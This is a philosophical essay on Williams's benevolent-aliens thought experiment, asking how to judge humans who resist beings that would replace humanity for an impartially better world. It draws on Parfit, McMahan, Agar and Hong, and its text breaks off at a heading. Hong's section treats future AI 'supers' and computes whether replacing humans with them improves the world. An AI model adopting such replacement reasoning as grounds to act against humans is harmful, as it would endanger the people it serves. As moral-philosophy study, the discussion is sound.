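# Fighting a better replacement for humanity out of loyalty: justified wrong, dirty hands, tragedy or moral error?

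## The benevolent replacers, and the possible verdicts on someone who fights them

The case of the benevolent aliens is a thought experiment in moral philosophy about whether human beings may take their own side. The English philosopher Bernard Williams (1929–2003) presented it at the end of *The Human Prejudice*, a Princeton University lecture listed under 2002 on downes.ca's *Bernard Williams*, a page of links to his work. Wise and kindly visitors from space conclude that things in this part of the universe will never go better until human beings are gone. Some humans might agree and help them, while others would fight. Williams ended by asking his listeners which side they were on. Someone who grants that the visitors are right about the outcome must still decide how to judge a person who fights them. The possible verdicts range from having done nothing wrong to having made a terrible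 mistake, with several in between.

Williams introduced the aliens because of a dispute about animals. Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher, holds that favouring a creature just because it is human is a prejudice, "speciesism", like racism and sexism. Williams replied that human beings matter more *to us*, and that we can think so without claiming that they matter more to the universe. No other animal on earth can ask us to justify this preference or dispute our justification, but visitors from space could.

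### Williams's visitors

Williams starts with visitors who mean harm. The American philosopher Robert Nozick had argued that people who claim a right to eat less intelligent animals must concede the same right to aliens who are as far above them in intelligence as they are above the animals. Williams thought little of this as an argument for vegetarianism, and added that if aliens proposed to eat us, it would be crazy to debate their rights. He quotes Max Stirner, a nineteenth-century egoist, who wrote that the tiger attacking him is in the right and that he is also in the right when he strikes it down. Films such as *Independence Day* present this kind of case, which Williams finds fairly easy because people are defending themselves. He also finds the case fairly easy when aliens come to help in ways that humans recognise as help.

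Williams then gives two harder cases. In one, the visitors are benevolent but unforgettably disgusting, and want to live quite closely with us. In the other, they are pleasant enough to look at, kind and reasonable, and far more experienced than humans at running peaceful societies. They have found that they need to run such societies, because too much self-assertion by one species, or too much cultural independence, leads to instability. So they will painlessly rid humans of their prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. He asks whether opponents of speciesism would want humans to join these aliens on principle, and not merely because resistance was hopeless.

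Williams expects the threatened humans to split. The *collaborators* support the aliens' plan because they think it is right, not out of cowardice. The *resisters* organise under banners such as "Defend humanity" and appeal to loyalty to their own species. Williams regards this loyalty as an ethical idea that people already live by, whatever its merits. He thinks utilitarians would probably collaborate.

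The collaborators' case depends on further assumptions. Even if humans and aliens share moral principles that bind any rational being, those principles might not settle how the two species should live together, and the best arrangement could be a non-aggression pact at a distance. But if they are to live together, the shared principles are not guaranteed to protect human prejudices, even as something to tolerate. The aliens may have learned from long experience that tolerating such prejudices leads to injustice. Williams concedes that the collaborators must be right on those assumptions.

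That concession leads Williams to his last and worst case. He had called the defence of humanity against hostile aliens ethically easy, but now he asks whether it, too, might be an irrational reaction. Fair-minded and farsighted aliens may know human history well enough to see that our prejudices are beyond reform, and that matters will improve only if we are removed. Williams does not say that informed and benevolent aliens would necessarily reach this conclusion, or that people who believe in universal moral principles would have to accept it. But those people *might* accept it, and if they were reluctant, he does not see how they could be sure that their reluctance was not, by their own standards, one more self-serving prejudice.

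Christopher Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, takes Williams's case as a challenge to philosophers who reject any special concern for humanity as such. They must either go along with the aliens or fall back on something like the prejudice they meant to give up. That reading seems right, and it explains why Williams, whose target is the collaborator's theory, scrutinizes the resister so little. Williams also leaves open how humanity would be removed. Killing everyone alive is very different from leaving the last generation without children, and a resister has a much stronger complaint against the killing.

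### Granting that the aliens are right

Suppose from here on that the aliens, or *replacers*, are right that the world would be *impartially better* without humans, meaning better when everyone's good, human or not, counts equally and nobody's own ties count extra. Suppose also that everyone knows this, including the resister. Williams would have objected to the first assumption, since he doubted that it makes sense to call the flourishing of one kind of creature "simply better" than that of another, and a judge has to deal with that doubt first. The assumptions are still worth making because they rule out two defences that would end the discussion early, namely that the replacers have miscalculated and that the resister could not have known they were right.

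Knowledge matters this much because an act can be wrong in more than one sense. The Philosophers' Magazine's *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* illustrates Derek Parfit's distinction between these senses with two men who each see a baby with a piece of candy, not knowing that it contains a deadly poison. One man snatches the candy for his own amusement and so saves the baby's life. The other, who is kinder, leaves the baby to enjoy it, and the baby dies. The kind man's act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense, because it would be wrong, in the ordinary sense, for someone who knew all the relevant facts. It is not wrong in the *belief-relative* sense, because it would have been fine had his beliefs been true. It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if he had reason to believe the candy was dangerous, for example because the wrapper carried a warning that he ignored.

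In any realistic invasion, people would have little beyond the aliens' word that human extinction was for the best, so their evidence would nearly always favour fighting. A resister could then be wrong given the facts but right given the evidence, which is an easy position to defend. That defence is unavailable if we stipulate that everyone knows the facts. But someone who knows every fact about the replacers can still be mistaken about what loyalty permits, and Parfit also allowed that an act can be wrong relative to the agent's *moral* beliefs. Whether such a mistake lessens blame is a separate question.

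### Permission, justification and rights

Jeff McMahan's *Self-Defense Against Justified Threateners* is the most useful source for the vocabulary of the verdicts. McMahan stipulates full knowledge in much the same way for a wartime case. In his terms, an act is *permissible* if it is not wrong, all things considered. It is *justified* if it is permissible and there is also a positive moral reason to do it that outweighs the moral reasons against. It is *required* if the moral reasons for it are decisive, so that not doing it would be wrong.

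By stipulation, the impartial reasons favour the replacers. If a resister may fight them anyway, the reason could be an *agent-relative permission* to give one's own life, projects or people more weight than an impartial observer would. This would make fighting permissible but not necessarily justified, since a permission can allow an act that is not what morality most favours.

Rights need a similar distinction. McMahan calls a permissible act against someone's right an *infringement* and an impermissible one a *violation*. (Judith Jarvis Thomson uses "infringement" for both.) Someone who is *liable* to a defensive harm has forfeited his right against it through his own conduct, so inflicting it does not wrong him. Where nobody is liable, harming people may still have a *lesser-evil justification* if it is the only way to avert a substantially greater harm to others.

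This last idea gives the replacers their best argument. They may be what McMahan calls *justified threateners*, agents who are morally justified in acting but will infringe the rights of the people they endanger. Classifying them this way does not establish anything about what those people may do in return.

### Seven verdicts and one rowing boat

An example shows how the verdicts differ. A father stands by a lake with one rowing boat. His daughter is drowning near one shore and four strangers near the other, and he can reach only one side in time. He rows to his daughter, and the four strangers drown.

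He may have done no wrong at all, in which case nobody has a complaint against him. He may grieve for the strangers, but he owes their families nothing beyond ordinary kindness.

Now suppose that he was the lifeguard on duty, so that the four had a claim on him in particular. He may still have been free to go to his daughter, but he broke an obligation to them. His act is then a *justified wrong*, permissible all things considered but still a wrong to someone. ("Justified" is looser here than in McMahan's usage, since the act need only be permissible.) What he still owes, or rightly feels, is the *moral remainder*. In a milder example from the philosopher W. D. Ross, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, someone who breaks a fairly trivial promise in order to help a person in need has done the right thing, but should still make it up to the person he let down.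 *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas* (2013) allows that the remainder may call for an explanation, an apology or compensation without giving any ground for blame or guilt.

*Dirty hands* is a harsher verdict, because it treats guilt as fitting. The American political theorist Michael Walzer named the problem in 1973 after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre. He had political leaders in mind, and wrote that the politician who does wrong in order to do right "will feel guilty" (quoted in Tillyris, *Dirty Hands and Suffering*). In the lake case, the verdict is that the father was right to save his daughter but still committed a grave wrong by abandoning the four. *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, C. A. J. Coady's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how strong this claim is. It means that the whole act, in its circumstances, is both right and wrong, rather than right in one respect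 and wrong in another. Critics call that confused, and Kai Nielsen objects that an agent who chooses the lesser evil may feel guilty without being guilty.

Nielsen's point implies that the father's misery, however deep, does not show that his hands are dirty. An army medic who has to amputate a leg without enough anaesthetic will feel intense regret, but she need not think that she did anything wrong, as she would if she felt guilty. A judge has to establish on other grounds that the father did wrong.

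The father may also have had no right choice. In a *tragic conflict*, every option involves a serious wrong. On the standard account of a moral dilemma, the agent ought to do each of two things and can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. If the father had rowed to the four, he would have wronged his daughter just as seriously. Dirty hands cases differ because they have a right choice, though it is morally dirty. In *Political Accountability and Moral Pollution*, Stephen de Wijze summarises Christopher Gowans's view that such tragedies arise when obligations to particular people clash with universal principles. A resister torn between the people around her and the impartially better future would be in much the same position.

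The remaining verdicts assume that he should have rowed to the four. He may have panicked, which can excuse him. McMahan suggests that even people who wrongly kill to escape their own imminent deaths might be fully excused. Or he may have been calm and acted from love of his child, a motive it would be wrong for him to lose. In that case the act is wrong but he is not a bad man for doing it, which Parfit called *blameless wrongdoing*. An excuse identifies something that went wrong in the agent, whereas here a good motive led to the wrong act. If neither panic nor love removes the blame, what he did was simply a moral error.

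The father at the lake has a stronger defense than the resister. He leaves people to die, which many people would forgive in a parent. A resister stops others from bringing about a great good, and may have to kill them to do it. The closer parallel is a father who throws another rescuer out of the boat because she was about to row to the four. Many who would forgive the first father would hesitate to forgive the second, so one verdict cannot cover all resistance. Hiding from the replacers, wrecking their machinery and killing them need to be judged separately.

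### The order of the questions

The seven verdicts narrow fastest if the judge takes the questions in this order.

1. What does "better" mean, and does it let the replacers act? If everyone must always bring about the impartially best outcome, then resisting is wrong and only the verdicts of error remain. If people are protected by a *constraint*, a moral bar on treating them in certain ways even when doing so would produce more good, all seven stay open.
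2. What can loyalty justify? If it permits people to put their own kind first, a resister who merely hides or refuses to cooperate has probably done no wrong at all. If it justifies nothing, she has to rest her case on rights, such as her own right to life, and "Defend humanity" drops out of the argument.
3. Have the replacers become liable to defensive harm? If they have, then necessary and proportionate force does not wrong them, and even a resister who kills may have done no wrong. If they have not, that verdict is gone for anyone who harms them, though it is still available to those who only hide.
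4. May humans fight replacers who have forfeited nothing? A yes points to justified wrong or dirty hands. A no means that fighting violates the replacers' rights, which leaves error, unless submitting would have been a serious wrong as well. Then the conflict is tragic.
5. What kind of wrong remains? If the resister owes explanation and amends but has no ground for guilt, hers was a justified wrong. If guilt is fitting even though she chose rightly, she has dirty hands. Here the judge also has to ask whether submission really would have been a serious wrong, since the verdict of tragedy depends on it.
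6. If resisting was simply a mistake, how much blame does the resister deserve? The answer turns on her fear, on her motives, and on whether she could have been expected to see that loyalty did not entitle her to fight. A resister who acted from a love that it would be wrong to lose stands in a different place from one who just hated aliens.

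## Settling what "better" means, and whether it lets the replacers act

The replacers argue that this part of the universe would be better without human beings, and conclude that they may remove humanity. Williams rejected the premise because he thought nothing is better in the sense they need. Even if he was wrong, it is open to doubt whether the conclusion follows.

### Whether anything is simply better

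In *The Human Prejudice*, Williams says that almost everyone in the Renaissance believed human beings had a definite importance in the scheme of things. Followers of the Italian poet Petrarch thought this importance lay in human excellence, while Martin Luther thought people were hideously fallen but that their fall mattered to God. Williams suspects the same assumption in Bertrand Russell's laments about how brief and tiny human life is beside the universe. Russell had in effect given humanity a very low score on a test of cosmic significance. Williams replies that there is no such test, because human activities matter from a human point of view and the cosmos has no point of view from which they could fail to matter.

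The phrase "simply better" reintroduces the test. Suppose someone defends insecticides by saying that it is simply better for humans to flourish than for insects to. Insects are among the most spectacular products of evolution, so it is unclear why the universe should prefer us. Williams's deeper complaint is that nobody can make sense of the universe having a preference at all.

He also criticizes the Ideal Observer, an imaginary being many utilitarians use who knows everything and takes in every creature's suffering equally. Williams says that experiencing this for even a few seconds would be an unendurable nightmare, and that people who really guided their actions by it would annihilate the planet if they could, along with any other planet as full of suffering as ours. This passage comes a few pages before he introduces the aliens, and it reads like an early version of them.

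If Williams is right, the replacers can say that they prefer a world without humans, and perhaps that their reasons are kind, but not that humans who disagree have missed a fact about the universe. The resister is then opposing what other beings want, as a people might oppose a neighbour's plans for their land, and anyone judging the conflict can go straight to questions of rights and the use of force.

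The resister still has a problem, however. Williams accepts that human sympathy already reaches other animals, that we have reason to extend it, and that we might one day meet creatures whose opinion of us we could respect. So a human being could conclude, by human standards, that a world with much more happiness and much less cruelty would be better than this one. "Impartially better", in the sense that everyone's good counts equally, requires no more than that. Williams would say that equal counting is itself a human idea and has no authority over the rest of human life. Someone can accept this objection to obeying the ranking and still agree that the aliens' world ranks higher.

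If Williams is wrong, the ranking has the authority he denied it, and the resister really is opposing something good. It then matters how theories of value rank a world where humans no longer exist.

### The arithmetic of replacement

*Group prioritarianism* (Frank Hong, 2024) has the most careful treatment of this. Hong is writing about future AI systems that might get far more well-being out of a given amount of resources than humans can, but his argument applies to any such beings. He calls them *supers*, short for "super-beneficiaries", a term from Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. He supposes that the resources that support one happy human could support ten supers, each with 100 times her well-being, and asks whether replacing her with them would be an improvement. If it would, the same swap could be repeated until a population of 100 humans had been replaced one at a time. If each step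 makes things better, and "better than" is transitive, then the world with only supers is the best of the series.

Each step counts as an improvement on almost every familiar theory. Suppose the human has a well-being of 1. On the total view, which adds up everyone's well-being, the swap replaces 1 with 1,000. On the average view, the first swap raises the average from 1 to about 10, and the last brings it to 100.

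Replacing the human with ten supers is a gain even for prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. Hong represents their view by taking the square root of each individual's well-being before adding. The human then contributes 1 and each super, with a well-being of 100, contributes 10, so the ten supers together contribute 100. This reduces the gain from a thousandfold to a hundredfold. There would still be a gain if well-being above the best human level counted for nothing, because ten beings at that level would outweigh one.

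Critical-level utilitarians think a new life improves the world only if its well-being is above some threshold. They could reject the replacement by setting the threshold far above the supers' well-being, but then they would have to recommend extinction for everyone, including the supers.

Of the views Hong surveys, only the strong *person-affecting* ones deny that the replacement is an improvement. On these views, one world is better than another only if somebody is better off in it. Hong assumes that nobody is better or worse off for never having existed. The supers would not otherwise have existed, so the replacement makes nobody better off and is not an improvement.

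It cannot leave things equally good either. Suppose the human world and a supers' world were equally good, and one of the supers then became happier. That is better for her, so the supers' world would now be better than the human one, although nobody in it would be better off than they would have been in the human one. To avoid this contradiction, someone who holds the strong view has to say that the two worlds are incomparable, and so are any two worlds with different people in them.

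Parfit's example about the environment shows why that is hard to accept. If the present generation conserves resources, it has a well-being of 100, and so do the people who come later. If it exploits them, it has 110, and a different set of later people has 50. Nearly everyone thinks conserving is better, but the strong view implies that it isn't, because exploitation makes no one worse off. Weak person-affecting views avoid this conclusion by treating the effect on particular people as one consideration among several, so they can also favor the swap.

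Hong's worlds differ in who comes to exist, while Williams's visitors may be planning to kill people who are already here. Those people exist whether or not the replacers act, and dying early is worse for them, so they have a complaint that a super who never comes into existence cannot have.

### A tenth of one per cent

Hong wants a theory on which only well-being matters and humanity still survives. He proposes *group prioritarianism*, the view that benefits to a group matter less the more well-being the group already has. In one of his examples, the choice is between a nature reserve and a shopping mall. The reserve would let 100 polar bears live with 5 units of well-being a year each, while the mall would give 1,000 people 1 extra unit each and wipe the bears out. The mall produces more well-being, but many people would still save the bears, and Hong uses his view to explain why.

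Let *x* be the percentage of all resources that goes to humans and *y* the percentage that goes to supers, so that *x* + *y* = 100. One per cent of the resources gives humans 1 unit of well-being and supers 1,000, because there are ten times as many supers and each is 100 times as happy. Using square roots again, the goodness of the world is

√(1000*y*) + √*x*.

At the best division, moving a sliver of resources from one group to the other makes no difference. So the marginal values must be equal: √1000 / (2√*y*) = 1 / (2√*x*). This simplifies to *y* = 1000*x*, which makes *x* equal to 100/1001, or about 0.1 per cent. Some other divisions show how the total behaves:

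| Share for humans | Supers' part | Humans' part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 223.61 | 7.07 | 230.68 |
| 1% | 314.64 | 1 | 315.64 |
| 0.1% | 316.07 | 0.32 | 316.39 |
| 0% | 316.23 | 0 | 316.23 |

If the supers were 10,000 times as efficient, the best share for humans would drop to 0.01 per cent. If we use the natural logarithm instead of the square root, the best split is about equal however efficient the supers are, because their advantage only adds a constant, which doesn't affect the best split. Humanity's share therefore depends heavily on the choice of function, which Hong does not try to settle.

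On any of these versions, full replacement is no longer best. Replacers who wanted the best outcome would stop before the last humans were gone, and a resister who fought only for a small human reserve would also be fighting for the best outcome. But the reserve adds very little. On the square-root version, the total without humans is only about one part in two thousand below the maximum, and that does not support a resister who wants to keep things as they are.

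Hong adds a further principle because, if groups matter in this way, a society could apparently improve itself by dividing into new groups. A population with a total well-being of 1,000 scores about 31.6 as one group. If it starts to oppress its bald members very slightly, and so splits into two groups with nearly 500 each, it scores about 44.7. To avoid this absurdity, Hong holds that worlds containing different groups are incomparable. A world with only humans is then neither better nor worse than a world with humans and supers. But once both groups exist, a world in which humans have died out is worse than one in which both continue. The second comparison applies to Williams's story, because his aliens are already here.

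There are several reasons to doubt that this is a victory for the resister. One is that the view's verdict depends on which groups count. If each individual were a separate group, the view would turn back into ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belonged to one group, it would turn into the total view. Hong says we can find out which groups matter only by consulting our judgments about which distributions are better, but the replacers dispute whether humanity deserves a share of its own. He also says he is inclined to adopt the principle of incomparability "in the interests of humanity", which an impartial judge would not accept as a reason.

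Hong considers another problem case for his view, a choice between doubling the well-being of an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living and adding one moderately happy member to a tiny royal family. If the first population is large enough, his view can favour adding the royal. He suggests that a different way of measuring a group's well-being might avoid this result, and otherwise thinks it is worth accepting for the sake of human survival.

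Group prioritarianism also does not obviously count everyone's good equally, because if two individuals are equally well off, the same benefit can count for more when it goes to the one in the poorer group. A replacer could reject the view for that reason alone.

Williams's aliens complain that human prejudice makes things worse for everyone, not that humans are inefficient. Hong's formula has no term for damage that one group does to another. On the figures above, full removal would come out best again if the presence of any humans at all reduced the supers' well-being by more than 0.1 per cent. So one can accept group prioritarianism and still grant that the replacers are right about the outcome.

 

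### From a better outcome to a permitted act

If replacing humanity would make the outcome better, it follows that the replacers may do it only if we add the premise that anyone may always bring about the best outcome. Hong openly assumes a premise of this kind, since he takes for granted that what we ought to do depends only on how good the consequences are. He does not claim that this is obviously true, and he mentions philosophers who think we can have reason to keep something valuable from being replaced by something more valuable.

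Williams raised the same difficulty about the Ideal Observer. Even if the observer's outlook reliably showed which states of affairs are better, we could still ask what that has to do with what each of us should try to achieve. Wild animals cause one another a great deal of suffering, and the observer would presumably prefer a world with less of it. Yet hardly anyone concludes that people should police nature. Utilitarians say that policing it would be an inefficient use of our time, but Williams found such answers unconvincing and thought the whole idea misrepresented our relations to nature.

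*What We Could Rationally Will* (Parfit 2002) illustrates the gap with three cases. In *Lifeboat*, the tide is rising, and we can rescue either five people from one rock or a woman, White, from another. In *Tunnel*, a runaway train will kill the five unless we divert it into another tunnel, where it will kill White. In *Bridge*, the only way to save the five is to open a trapdoor under White by remote control, so that she falls in front of the train and triggers its automatic brake. One person dies and five live in each case, so the outcomes are equally good. Almost everyone thinks we may save the five in *Lifeboat*, and most people think so in *Tunnel*, but most also think it would be wrong to open the trapdoor in *Bridge*.

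Some people reject that last judgment and would save as many lives as possible every time. They can conclude that an act is permitted because its outcome is better, so they can let the replacers proceed. Everyone else has to consider what the replacers would do to people and gain by doing it.

### Whether new lives can make killing the lesser evil

The replacers' best hope is a lesser-evil justification, which depends on averting a substantially greater harm. In an extreme example from Parfit, a nuclear power station is about to explode and kill a million people, and you can prevent it only by killing Green, an innocent person who would otherwise survive because she is underground. Most people think you may kill her. Judith Jarvis Thomson would disagree, because she thinks each person's right not to be killed holds however many lives are at stake.

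Hong's swap does not have this structure. If the replacers do not make it, the ten supers never exist, and nobody has been spared or denied anything. The swap would produce a real gain on most theories of value, but it would not prevent a harm.

Agar (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, distinguishes a *supreme emergency*, in which people are sacrificed to prevent great harm, from a *supreme opportunity*, in which they are sacrificed to secure a great benefit. It is a supreme emergency when a few power-plant workers die so that a reactor does not destroy a town. Medical research offers many supreme opportunities, but strict rules still limit what researchers may do to human subjects, even where looser rules would bring large benefits. So among persons, at least, securing a benefit does not seem to justify what preventing a comparable harm might.

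Parfit's own principle is less strict. He holds that it is wrong to harm people without their consent unless this is the only way to achieve "some good aim" and the harm is not too great given how good the aim is. Creating very happy lives could count as a good aim, so the question is whether the harm is proportionate. If a single step in Hong's series were carried out by killing, someone would kill a woman so that ten people far happier than she was could come into existence. Few people would allow this. Doing it eight billion times vastly increases the total gain, but the number of deaths grows at the same rate, so the gain per death stays the same.

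A defender of the replacers can reply that new lives must count for something. Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, imagines a world that has all the sentient animals we know but no persons. A God-like observer must decide whether to add persons, who would make the other animals' lives worse but many of whom would have rich and fulfilling lives. Douglas thinks it is not at all clear that adding them would be wrong, which seems correct. So the value of new lives may outweigh some harms to those who already exist. But the observer does not kill the animals to make room for persons, and adding persons would be much harder to defend if he did.

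The replacers have a stronger case if removing humans would prevent harm. People hurt one another, but it would be odd to protect the victims by killing them along with everyone else. The animals that humans raise and kill are a better example, because they already exist and would be spared, as would any neighbours of the aliens whom human prejudice was going to injure. If such harms are great enough, they might justify removing humans, but only if nothing gentler would work. The aliens would have to explain why they could not separate humans from those they harm, or let the last generation live out its life without children. Williams stipulates that human prejudices cannot be reformed, which leaves open whether they could be contained.

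### Means, side effects and obstacles

It may also matter whether the deaths would help bring about the better outcome. Agar, drawing on the futurist Ray Kurzweil, considers beings who turn all available matter, including human brains and bodies, into something that thinks. Humans would then be raw material, and the case would resemble *Bridge*, where White's body stops the train. If the replacers instead took the planet's resources for their own use, foreseeing that humans would starve, the case would be closer to *Tunnel*, where White's death plays no part in saving the five.

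Williams's aliens fit neither description. They want humans gone because things will not improve while humans are around, which makes humanity an *obstacle*. One way to tell the difference is to ask whether the plan would go just as well if the victims had never been there. In *Bridge* it would fail, because nothing would stop the train. In *Tunnel* and in Williams's case it would succeed. So the aliens do not exploit anyone, but unlike the people who divert the train, they aim to remove the victims. The rescuers in *Tunnel* would be delighted if White jumped clear of the track, whereas the aliens would have to go after any humans who escaped and hid.

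That makes removing an obstacle look worse than causing a side effect, though perhaps not as bad as using someone. It also makes killing harder for the replacers to justify. They need humans out of the way, and death is only one method. If exile or childlessness would be enough, killing is unnecessary and fails even Parfit's permissive principle.

The resister might object more simply that the replacers treat humanity merely as a means. Parfit's discussion suggests that this objection is mistaken, even if the replacers would put human bodies to use. On his account, we do not treat people merely as means if a moral belief or concern for them governs our conduct towards them in some important way. He tells of bandits who held up his mother's boat on a Chinese river in the 1930s. Their principles allowed them to take only half of anyone's property, so they let her choose whether to give up her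 engagement ring or her wedding ring. They may have acted wrongly, but they did not regard her as a mere tool. Parfit would say the same of someone who kills Green but would have killed himself instead if that had been possible.

Fair-minded replacers could pass this test, provided they were willing to remove themselves if they were the ones holding everybody else back. Passing would show that they do not hold humans in contempt, but it would not settle whether the harm is necessary and proportionate.

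### Whether humans could consent

A replacer might say that humans have no complaint because they could rationally agree to be replaced. This idea goes back to Kant, who wrote that someone deceived by a lying promise "cannot possibly agree" to being treated that way. Parfit distinguishes two principles that one might draw from Kant's remark.

The *Veto Principle* rules out treating people in any way they do not agree to, or would not agree to if they had the chance. A single unwilling human could then stop the replacers. Parfit thinks the principle is clearly false. In his example *Earthquake*, you and a stranger, Black, are trapped in collapsing wreckage, and rescuers can save either her life or your leg. It would be permissible for them to save Black even if you refuse. When an act affects several people, there may be no option they would all accept, and the Veto Principle would then make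 every option wrong.

Parfit prefers the *Rational Consent Principle*, on which it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to if they knew the relevant facts. Whether this helps the replacers depends on what it is rational to accept. Parfit thinks we often have sufficient reason to do either what is best for ourselves or what is impartially best. You could therefore rationally either keep your leg or give it up to save Black's life. Black could not rationally give up her life to save your leg, at least if she is young and can expect to live well. So saving Black is the only act to which both of you could rationally consent.

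White could rationally choose to die so that the five could live. Parfit adds that it should make no difference to her whether she dies as a side effect or as a means, so the principle does not rule out opening the trapdoor in *Bridge*. By the same reasoning, a human who knew that the replacers were right could perhaps rationally consent to being removed. She could also share some of their hopes. Parfit (2017) wrote that future humans, or "supra-humans", might achieve great goods that we cannot now imagine. But he was describing what could follow if humanity survived its present dangers, and a person may want successors without wanting them to kill her.

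Black's case also shows that some sacrifices are too great for what they achieve. It is doubtful whether it would be rational to die so that happier strangers can exist, since they would miss nothing if they never did. White gives up only her own life, but a parent facing the replacers would also be agreeing to her children's deaths. Parfit sees a related problem in a version of *Earthquake* where you must choose between saving Black's life and saving your own child's leg. Black may be unable to consent to your saving the leg, which would make saving it wrong. Parfit suggests that the principle might need weakening, so that a lack of possible consent counts strongly against an act without always making it wrong, and a parent's special obligation could outweigh it. What such ties can justify is a question about loyalty, but they also make it harder to say what a human could reasonably accept.

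Parfit considers a revised principle that asks whether people could have given *unconditional* consent in advance, meaning consent that they could not later withdraw. It could be rational to give such consent to painful surgery, or to losing a leg for Black's sake, but seldom to sex, because whether one is willing at the time changes the nature of the act. It is unclear which of these the removal of humanity resembles. A painless death might be much the same whether or not one had changed one's mind. But choosing to make way for others would be admirable in a way that being cleared away by them would not.

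Even if humans could rationally consent to being replaced, the replacers would have to go ahead only if someone else could not rationally consent to their holding back. In *Bridge* this may be true of the five, who would die, and Parfit admits that his principle might therefore require us to kill White, which many people would find hard to believe. But beings who never exist are not treated in any way. The existing replacers would lose only an improvement in their lives, which they could rationally forgo, as you could forgo your leg. Only those whom humans would otherwise seriously harm might be in the position of the five.

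It also would not follow that the replacers may go ahead. *Bridge* passes the consent test, and Parfit grants that it may still be wrong for a reason the test does not capture. *The Superfluity of Hypothetical Consent* (2010), a post on a philosophy blog, raises a more basic worry about a later version of the principle in Parfit's *On What Matters*. If everyone could rationally consent to an act, that may only be a sign that there are good reasons for it, and counting the possible consent as a further reason would count them twice. Applied here, the objection is that if humans could rationally agree to be replaced, this shows little more than that the outcome is good enough to die for. Humans can grant that and still ask what gives the replacers permission to kill them.

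### Whether higher beings may sacrifice lower ones

So far we have assumed that humans and replacers have the same moral status. If the replacers had a higher one, they might stand to us as we stand to sheep, and the rule against sacrificing persons for benefits might not protect us from them.

Agar argues that there could be beings with a higher moral status than persons. He has in mind *post-persons*, humans whose mental powers have been enhanced far beyond the present range, but most of what he says would apply to aliens. The bioethicist Allen Buchanan had denied that such a status is possible, because he thinks personhood is a threshold. On his view, once a being can reason about what to do and can hold others to account, more intelligence makes it cleverer but doesn't raise its moral status. Agar answers that thresholds can be weak as well as strong. A language school may put students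 with different levels of Spanish in the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class above it. Personhood could work the same way, so that ordinary differences in mental powers between people don't affect their status but a very large one would.

He then gives an inductive argument. We already recognise three levels of status, with rocks at the bottom, then sentient animals such as sheep, then persons. There seems to be no limit to how far practical reasoning could improve, so it would be surprising if there were no further levels. Agar thinks we could not properly understand the capacity that qualified a being for a higher level, since we would need to have it ourselves to understand it. He thinks we should defer to sincere and much cleverer beings about this, as he defers to mathematicians who tell him 0.99 recurring equals 1.

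McMahan, as Agar reports him, suggests that persons have a very high but not absolute degree of inviolability, and that higher beings might have more. It could then be wrong to sacrifice a higher being to save a number of humans, even if it would be right to sacrifice another human to save them. This higher status makes it harder to justify killing higher beings, but does not by itself make it easier to justify killing us.

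Agar needs supreme opportunities to get that result. He offers two possible explanations of why persons may not be sacrificed to benefit other persons. The first is that persons have some feature, such as their capacity for practical reason, which they would keep whoever else arrived. The second is that they have the highest status of all the beings involved, which they would lose if higher beings appeared. Agar favours the second because we already sacrifice lower beings for the good of higher ones. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we do painful and lethal experiments on rhesus monkeys to treat human diseases.

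This is weak support. The monkeys are the only example that involves sacrificing a creature with interests of its own, and people such as Singer dispute whether we may treat them like that. Someone who rejects speciesism will not accept the experiments as evidence of what higher beings may do to lower ones. Douglas notices a related flaw in another of Agar's arguments, which infers from the fate of animals that post-persons would leave ordinary persons worse off. Agar assumes that post-persons would always treat us justifiably, but humans often mistreat animals, so the fate of animals is poor evidence of how justified treatment would affect us. Likewise, how humans behave towards monkeys is a poor guide to what morality permits.

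The appeal to deference has a gap too. A mathematician can take a student through a proof that 0.99 recurring equals 1, but if Agar is right about higher status, nobody could show humans why the replacers have it. Humans would have to take it on trust from the beings who stood to gain. Assuming that the replacers are honest and clever does not close this gap, because it is an open question whether superior reasoners would agree about morality as they do about arithmetic.

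*Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas 2012) discusses another model of status, which David DeGrazia tentatively defends. On this model, all sentient beings have the same status, but some are owed more because their interests are stronger or more numerous. We should normally save a human before a dog, and perhaps an alien before a human, but giving aliens priority in a rescue is much weaker than permitting them to kill those they compete with. *Radical enhancement as a moral status de-enhancer* (Gray 2020) ties status to vulnerability. On this view, beings who could control their own mental states, and so reduce their suffering, would be less vulnerable than we are and would have a lower status, even if their inner lives were more valuable. That conclusion is hard to believe, because it seems to imply that people lose status as they become more resilient. Still, it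 shows that who has higher status depends on what status is based on, and an argument for removing humanity would need a firmer basis.

Agar thinks that creating post-persons would be wrong because they might then be entitled to sacrifice the rest of us, and those they sacrificed could complain only about the people who had made them. Williams's humans would not have even that complaint, since nobody on earth made the aliens. If Agar is right about moral status, removing humans might infringe no right that they still hold against such beings. If he is wrong, the replacers need a lesser-evil justification, which they have only if removing humans prevents great harm that nothing gentler would prevent. Even then, the justification would permit the replacers to act without settling whether the people they were about to kill had to submit, just as a bomber crew's justification for a raid does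 not make it wrong for the villagers below to shoot back.

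## Weighing loyalty: what it justifies and what it leaves unjustified

Villagers who shoot back at a bomber can justify it as self-defence, because the bomber is about to kill them. Williams's resisters could justify fighting the replacers in the same way, but they appeal to loyalty with their banner, "Defend humanity". It is not obvious that loyalty adds anything to the self-defence case.

Loyalty might provide three different things, as the example of a mother with a sick son shows. She worries about him more than about the children next door, and nobody thinks she should stop, so loyalty can be a *reason to care more* about one's own people. She has one dose of a medicine that would cure him or, split in half, would cure two of the neighbours' children, and she gives it to him. For that she needs something further, a *permission not to promote the best outcome*. If she had no medicine,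 she might break into the neighbours' house and take theirs, so that a child there died instead. For that she would need a *permission to harm others*, and hardly anyone thinks that a mother's love provides one.

Someone who hopes that humanity will survive needs only the reason to care. A resister who hides from the replacers needs permission not to promote the best outcome, since we are assuming that the best outcome involves her removal. If she blows up their ship with the crew on board, she needs permission to harm.

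### What Williams argues for

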